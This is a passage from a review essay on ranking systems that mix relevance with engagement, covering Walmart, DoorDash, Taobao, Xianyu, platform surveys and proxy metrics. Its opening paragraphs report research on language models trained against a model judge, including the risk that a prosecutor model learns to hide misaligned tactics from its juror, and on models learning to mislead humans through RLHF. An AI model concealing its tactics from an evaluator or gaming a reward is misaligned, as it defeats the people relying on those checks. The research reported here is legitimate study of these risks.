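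In the Old Bailey experiment, the same model played the juror, counted the misaligned tactics and imposed the penalties, so a prosecutor could have learned to hide its tactics from that model instead of giving them up. Wei and colleagues found similar trade-offs when another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played the juror. They also asked doctoral students to review the judge's verdicts on 30 sets of arguments, some from prosecutors trained with the penalty. The students agreed with 95 per cent of the verdicts (kappa 0.81). This makes large-scale concealment unlikely, but the students saw the judge's answers first, which may have influenced them. The sample also left out prosecutors trained without a penalty, so the students did not check the highest fabrication counts.

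People checked 20 texts for each of El and Zou's deception measures. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, four of the measures scored from 0.89 to 0.91, and encouragement of unsafe acts scored only 0.75.

In all the experiments with simulated users, people judged finished models or checked labels but did not supply the training feedback. Williams and colleagues explain that training on real users would require releasing successive versions of the chatbot and collecting ratings for each, which would be very costly and, in settings like theirs, might be unethical. They cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which found similar effects with human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

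## Tests of training that combines relevance with business metrics

Several companies now train one model on both relevance and user behaviour. Others have tried to improve their metrics, or to find out which short-term metrics predict lasting effects. Most have checked the results against business metrics, and only a few have asked users.

### Walmart's sponsored search

Whether an advert appears in Walmart's search results depends on an auction and the advertiser's budget, so a relevant advert may have few clicks because few people saw it. Desai, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Supervision for Walmart's Sponsored Search Retrieval*, therefore built their training target mainly from relevance. They used it to train a retriever, a fast model that picks 25 adverts for a query.

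Human graders and language models first grade each pair of query and product from 0 to 4. Pairs graded 0 to 2 count as irrelevant, and no amount of engagement can raise their target. For pairs graded 3 or 4, the target is

y = 0.85 × (0.6r + 0.3p + 0.1c) + 0.15e

Here r is 0.5 for a grade of 3 and 1 for a grade of 4. The term p is larger when Walmart's existing systems rank the product higher, and c is the share of those systems that find it. The term e is the product's past engagement relative to other products for the same query, counting an order as 15 clicks. One training loss moves the model's similarity score for each pair towards its target, and another pushes matching products above the rest.

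Moving from grade 3 to grade 4 adds 0.255 to the target, while engagement can add only about 0.145. So if the existing systems treat two products alike, the better match always has the higher target. But p can add up to 0.255, so a popular grade 3 product at the top of the existing results can have a higher target than a grade 4 product far down the list. If past clicks helped produce the existing order, p carries some of their influence into the target.

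On 30,303 test queries, NDCG@25 was 0.867 for the existing system, 0.913 for a version trained without engagement and 0.916 for the version trained with it. Adding engagement also raised the share of retrieved products in the top tenth for engagement by 7 percentage points. Engagement therefore helped the retriever choose popular products among relevant ones without reducing measured relevance, though a model supplied the relevance grades where human grades were missing.

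In the live test, the add-to-cart rate rose by 0.99 per cent, but advertising revenue, conversion and sales did not change significantly. Search pages viewed per session rose by 0.63 per cent. Desai and colleagues present this as part of a positive trend, but Bing's ranking bug also made people search more. Desai and colleagues did not ask shoppers about the results.

### DoorDash's weighted score

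The delivery company DoorDash gives neither objective priority. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce*, trained one network to predict clicks, additions to the cart, purchases and relevance. For relevance, they fine-tuned a small OpenAI model on about 600,000 human-graded pairs and had it label more than 100 million others as irrelevant (0), moderately relevant (1) or highly relevant (2). The ranking score is

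S = α × P(click) + β × P(cart) + γ × P(purchase) + (1 − α − β − γ) × s

where s is the expected relevance grade, calculated as P(grade ≥ 1) + P(grade ≥ 2).

When the objectives conflict, their weights determine which one is favoured. In an invented example that uses only purchases and relevance, one product has an expected relevance grade of 1.8 and a 2 per cent chance of purchase, while another has a grade of 0.9 and a 30 per cent chance. The more relevant product ranks first only if relevance has a weight above about 0.24.

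Training a model on relevance barely improved the relevance of its rankings when the final score left out the relevance prediction. The relevance NDCG@10 was 0.812 for a model trained only on engagement and 0.823 for one that also learned relevance but did not use it in ranking. Sorting products by the relevance prediction gave 0.962. The results list this score beside a purchase NDCG@10 of 0.627, almost the same as the engagement-only model's 0.628. They don't show that one ranking achieved both scores, because the 0.962 comes from sorting by the relevance prediction and the 0.627 from sorting by the purchase prediction. In a separate analysis of combined scores, Chen and colleagues found that a modest weight on relevance improved relevance substantially while reducing purchase performance only slightly.

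In a three-week live test, the add-to-cart rate rose by 1.16 per cent, conversion by 1.10 per cent and the value of orders by 0.50 per cent, all significant increases. The paper lists long-term user satisfaction as a future addition.

### Taobao puts the click first

The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a home-page recommender from Taobao's RecGPT team, in which a language model predicts what a shopper wants and a retriever finds matching products. Because there is no search query, a product counts as relevant if it fits the language model's prediction.

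The team want the retriever to put products that are both clicked and relevant first, then unclicked but relevant ones, then those that are neither. The loss is

L = L(clicks) + 0.5 × L(relevance)

For a clicked product with score s, the click loss is

−log [ e^s / (e^s + Σ e^(sⱼ)) ]

where the sum covers the products the shopper didn't click. The relevance loss has a similar form but compares products that fit the guess with products that don't. To avoid a conflict, it never sets an unclicked relevant product against a clicked irrelevant one. Only the click loss covers that pair, and it favours the click.

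The language model is also trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the live ranker's click predictions for the products its output retrieves. The reward counts only if the output meets minimum scores for length, diversity and quality, with the quality score coming from a model trained on human preferences. At JD.com, a reward from the ranker alone made the recommender worse at finding the items users chose. But at Taobao, the hit rate for the categories users later clicked rose from 34.6 to 36.9 per cent. This suggests that the model did more than exploit the ranker's errors, although matching a category is much easier than matching a product.

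The live test compared the whole system with its predecessor. In the main feed, the click rate rose by 1.00 per cent, transactions by 1.97 per cent and daily users by 0.56 per cent. The new version also changed how the system stores information about shoppers and represents products, so we can't tell from the test what the relevance loss contributed.

The RecGPT team ran a cleaner test of a remedy for forgetting. They mixed general text into the training data, about 10 per cent in the first stage and 20 per cent in the second, and compared this model with one trained without it. On a test of school mathematics, the original model scored 94.3 per cent, the model trained with general text 92.7 and the model trained without it 4.7. The model trained with general text also predicted the categories shoppers clicked more accurately, with a hit rate of 30.5 per cent compared with 22.5. By contrast,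 protecting general ability with ORBIT had reduced recommendation accuracy. The results may differ because Taobao's model has to interpret a shopper's history and describe their interests in words, which draws on the abilities that general text preserves.

### Xianyu's two-stage training

Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, used to sort search results into four relevance levels and then by predicted click rate within each level. A popular item with a slightly looser match could therefore never overtake a closer match. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *PRECTR*, replaced this rule with a single prediction:

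P(click) = Σ P(click | level i) × P(level i)

Their training follows the sequence that raises the question of drift. They first train the relevance part of the model to predict the four levels. They then train the whole model on clicks, with the learning rate for the relevance part cut to a tenth. To discourage irrelevant results, they add a penalty in the second stage:

L = L(clicks) + 0.3 × KL(desired order ‖ model's order)

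In the desired order, a clicked item has a priority of 4, and an unclicked item's priority is its relevance level, from 1 to 4. A softmax function turns both these priorities and the model's scores into probabilities. The penalty ignores the relevance of clicked items, so if someone searches for a mobile phone and clicks on a phone cover, the cover gets full priority. Chen and colleagues say clicked items should come before all unclicked ones, but these settings give a strongly relevant unclicked item the same priority as a clicked one.

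They measured relevance as the closeness in meaning between the query and the top ten items, as judged by their own language model. The full system scored 0.7561, compared with 0.7559 without the penalty and 0.7534 without the separate relevance stage. Training on relevance first helped slightly, as it did at LinkedIn. The penalty made almost no difference, which they suggest is because most of the training examples were already highly relevant. In a seven-day live test, the click rate rose by 0.4 per cent and the value of goods sold by 1.1 per cent.

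Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRECTR-V2*, tackled that shortage of poor matches. They copied strongly relevant items that users had clicked, added random noise to the numbers representing their text, and gave the copies a lower relevance level. For each pair, the model learns to score the real item (f₊) above the copy (f₋) with the loss

log(1 + e^max(0, m − (f₊ − f₋)))

which stops pushing the scores apart once the real item leads by m, set at 0.075. In an earlier version without this limit, the gap kept growing and the click predictions became less accurate.

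In a live test, the new system raised orders per user by 1.39 per cent and the value of goods sold by 3.18 per cent. The team also checked the top ten results by hand and found that the share of irrelevant items was 0.15 percentage points higher than with the first PRECTR. The reported relative increase of 1.09 per cent implies that the share rose from about 13.8 to 13.9 per cent, or one more irrelevant item in every 67 pages of ten results. Cao and colleagues attribute the increase to personalisation and call it negligible. They give no margin of error, so it may be due to chance. But this is a rare case in which people graded a production ranker's results, and it suggests a tiny loss of relevance alongside a clear gain in sales.

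| System | How it combines the objectives | What gives way in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Engagement counts only for relevant products | Engagement |
| DoorDash | Weighted sum | Depends on the weights |
| RecGPT-V3 retriever | Clicks first, then relevance | Relevance |
| PRECTR | Relevance helps to predict clicks | Usually relevance |

All four systems improved at least one business metric, so putting relevance first doesn't necessarily hurt the business. The sizes of the gains can't show which arrangement is best, because the companies started from different systems. None of the companies reported asking users in the live tests whether the new results served them better.

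### Surveys and quality ratings

A company can also add people's judgements to the ranking score. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a 2024 report by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven were using surveys about individual items, such as "Is this post worth your time?" As at YouTube, a model predicts the answers of everyone who wasn't asked or didn't reply. Platforms may also add quality ratings, which don't depend on the viewer and come from paid raters, classifiers or simple rules.

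These survey predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explain only about 4 per cent of the variation. The wording of the survey also matters. Users so often choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale that YouTube once offered "not good" and four degrees of praise, ending in "absolutely outstanding". Some platforms have looked for questions whose answers match their existing quality scores. This can help justify demoting low-quality posts, but answers to questions chosen this way are no longer independent evidence that users agree.

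Some tests have nonetheless found benefits as judged by users. Facebook trained a model to predict which posts people would dismiss with the "X" in the corner and used it in ranking. Survey scores for "worth your time" rose by 3.3 per cent compared with the control group, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. In a separate 15-day test, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent.

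Quality ratings can reduce engagement at first and increase it later. Facebook removed some of its quality terms, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had lowered watch time by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but eventually raised it. Many of the workshop's participants believed that quality ratings improve long-term retention. Several platforms reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey responses was linked to retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this.

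Retention isn't the same as user utility, and overall satisfaction is hard to change. Ranking changes typically shift broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 answers in each group, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 157,000. In a 2018 Facebook test, the meaningful-interactions ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5 per cent, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing. These results complicate Hagey and Horwitz's account that many users surveyed that summer felt their feeds had got worse. The average may hide users who were worse off, or the two surveys may have measured different things.

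### Learning from past A/B tests

If a company can't wait for long-run results, it can check which short-run metrics predicted them in earlier tests. Comparing tests is better than comparing users, because someone with a lot of free time will both click more and come back more often, even if clicking doesn't cause people to come back.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 A/B tests of a recommender at Google. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-run effect:

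quality = ρ / √(1 + N/V)

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics, N is the random error in measuring the proxy, and V is how much the true effect on the proxy varies between tests. N shrinks as tests get larger, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test, as these invented figures show:

| Proxy | ρ | N/V in a small test | Quality, small test | Quality, ten times the users |
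|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the goal but noisy | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Further from the goal but precise | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

If one group in a test happens to contain more active users, both the proxy and the long-run metric will look better for that group, even if the change had no effect. Tripuraneni and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate this shared noise from the true effects. Their best combination of three metrics had a quality of 0.302 on tests not used to build it, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method and at most 0.258 for a single metric.

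If effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the chance that the proxy and the true long-run effect point the same way is

1/2 + arcsin(quality) / π

For a quality of 0.302, this is about 60 per cent. The figure includes many tests with effects close to zero, where the direction hardly matters, and companies usually act only on significant results. At that rate, one short test is still weak evidence, even with a carefully chosen proxy.

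Netflix can often measure both the goal and the proxy in the same test, but it can measure the proxy more precisely. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, analysed 15 Netflix tests in which the goal was plays and the proxy was clicks. Clicks were about six times as sensitive to changes. The best decision rule used a weighted average of the two. Clicks received 52 per cent of the weight with 5 million users in each group, but only about 10 per cent with 25 million, because the test was then large enough to measure plays precisely.

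Chou's simulations also show why a larger test can't make up for a poor proxy. If a change affects the proxy but not the goal, a larger test is more likely to find the effect on the proxy significant, so a company that looks only at the proxy launches more useless changes. With Chou's settings and a correlation of 0.8 between the true effects on the proxy and the goal, the chance of launching a useless change works out at about 28 per cent with 1,000 users per group and 45 per cent with 20,000. Testing the goal itself keeps that risk at 5 per cent.

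### How a tested proxy can still mislead

In statistics, a surrogate is a short-run metric that stands in for a later outcome. In the surrogate paradox, a change improves the surrogate but harms the outcome, even though the two usually rise together. For example, if each 1 per cent increase in clicks normally adds 0.1 per cent to later visits, a company whose misleading titles raise clicks by 2 per cent will predict 0.2 per cent more visits. But if the titles also reduce users' trust, and this lowers visits by 0.5 per cent, visits will fall by 0.3 per cent overall.

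The usual methods avoid this problem by assuming that the whole long-run effect passes through the chosen short-run metrics. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) notes that this assumption can't be tested in practice, and that estimates may be biased if it fails. Past experiments can suggest where the assumption has held, but only for similar changes. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds a link between engagement on day 7 and engagement on day 60. If a team then sends users a notification every seven days, engagement on day 7 will rise for a new reason, and the old link may disappear.

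Companies also tend to stop a test early if it looks harmful, so they have less evidence about the long-term effects of harmful changes. Using ordinary usage data instead brings back the problem of active users. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, estimates from such data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Sigerson and colleagues therefore recommend running at least a few long experiments to check any surrogate.

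### When a language model supplies the relevance grades

One objection to joint training is that it adds another proxy. A ranker trained on a language model's relevance labels may learn the labeller's mistakes, and further training may make them worse. DoorDash's labeller matched the human grade in 89 per cent of held-out cases. If it did equally well on all 100 million pairs, about 11 million labels would be wrong. Random mistakes partly cancel out in training, but the ranker would learn consistent ones, such as overrating titles that repeat the query, and sellers could exploit them.

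Engagement can also affect the relevance labels. At DoorDash, a larger language model regraded products that human graders had marked irrelevant but that were popular for the query. The team kept the higher of the two grades if the product belonged to a category their system expected for the query, and the lower one otherwise. Since the human grade was already the lowest possible, this check could raise a popular product's grade but never lower it. Some of those corrections were surely right, because graders make mistakes, but the team had no matching check for popular products that graders had overrated.

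DoorDash's 0.962 isn't conclusive because, as at LinkedIn, the same model supplied both the training labels and the test. Walmart's test is somewhat more independent because it combined human grades with grades from a different model, although Walmart had fine-tuned both kinds of model on its own data. At Xianyu, a language model rated relevance higher with the first PRECTR, while human checkers rated it slightly lower with the second. The two checks covered different changes, so the human result doesn't prove that the language model was wrong.

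The best evidence against the objection comes from Yu and colleagues' experiments on Baidu and Sogou data, in which rankers trained on a language model's labels did better overall on human grades than rankers trained on clicks. A ranker is also less likely to exploit its labeller than a chatbot in reinforcement learning, because it scores existing products instead of writing new text to raise a judge's score. RecGPT-V3 limits this risk in its reinforcement learning by requiring only a minimum quality score, so scores above the minimum add no reward. Meta's cap on reward-model win rates has a similar purpose.

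Gao, Schulman and Hilton detected over-optimisation in chatbots by tracking the score of a second, larger reward model, which stood in for human graders. But none of these production teams reported tracking human-graded relevance as they trained longer or gave the labelling model's labels more weight. A company could do so with a modest set of human grades kept out of both training and the labeller's fine-tuning. Engineers would know to stop when the labeller's score kept rising but the human score stalled or fell.
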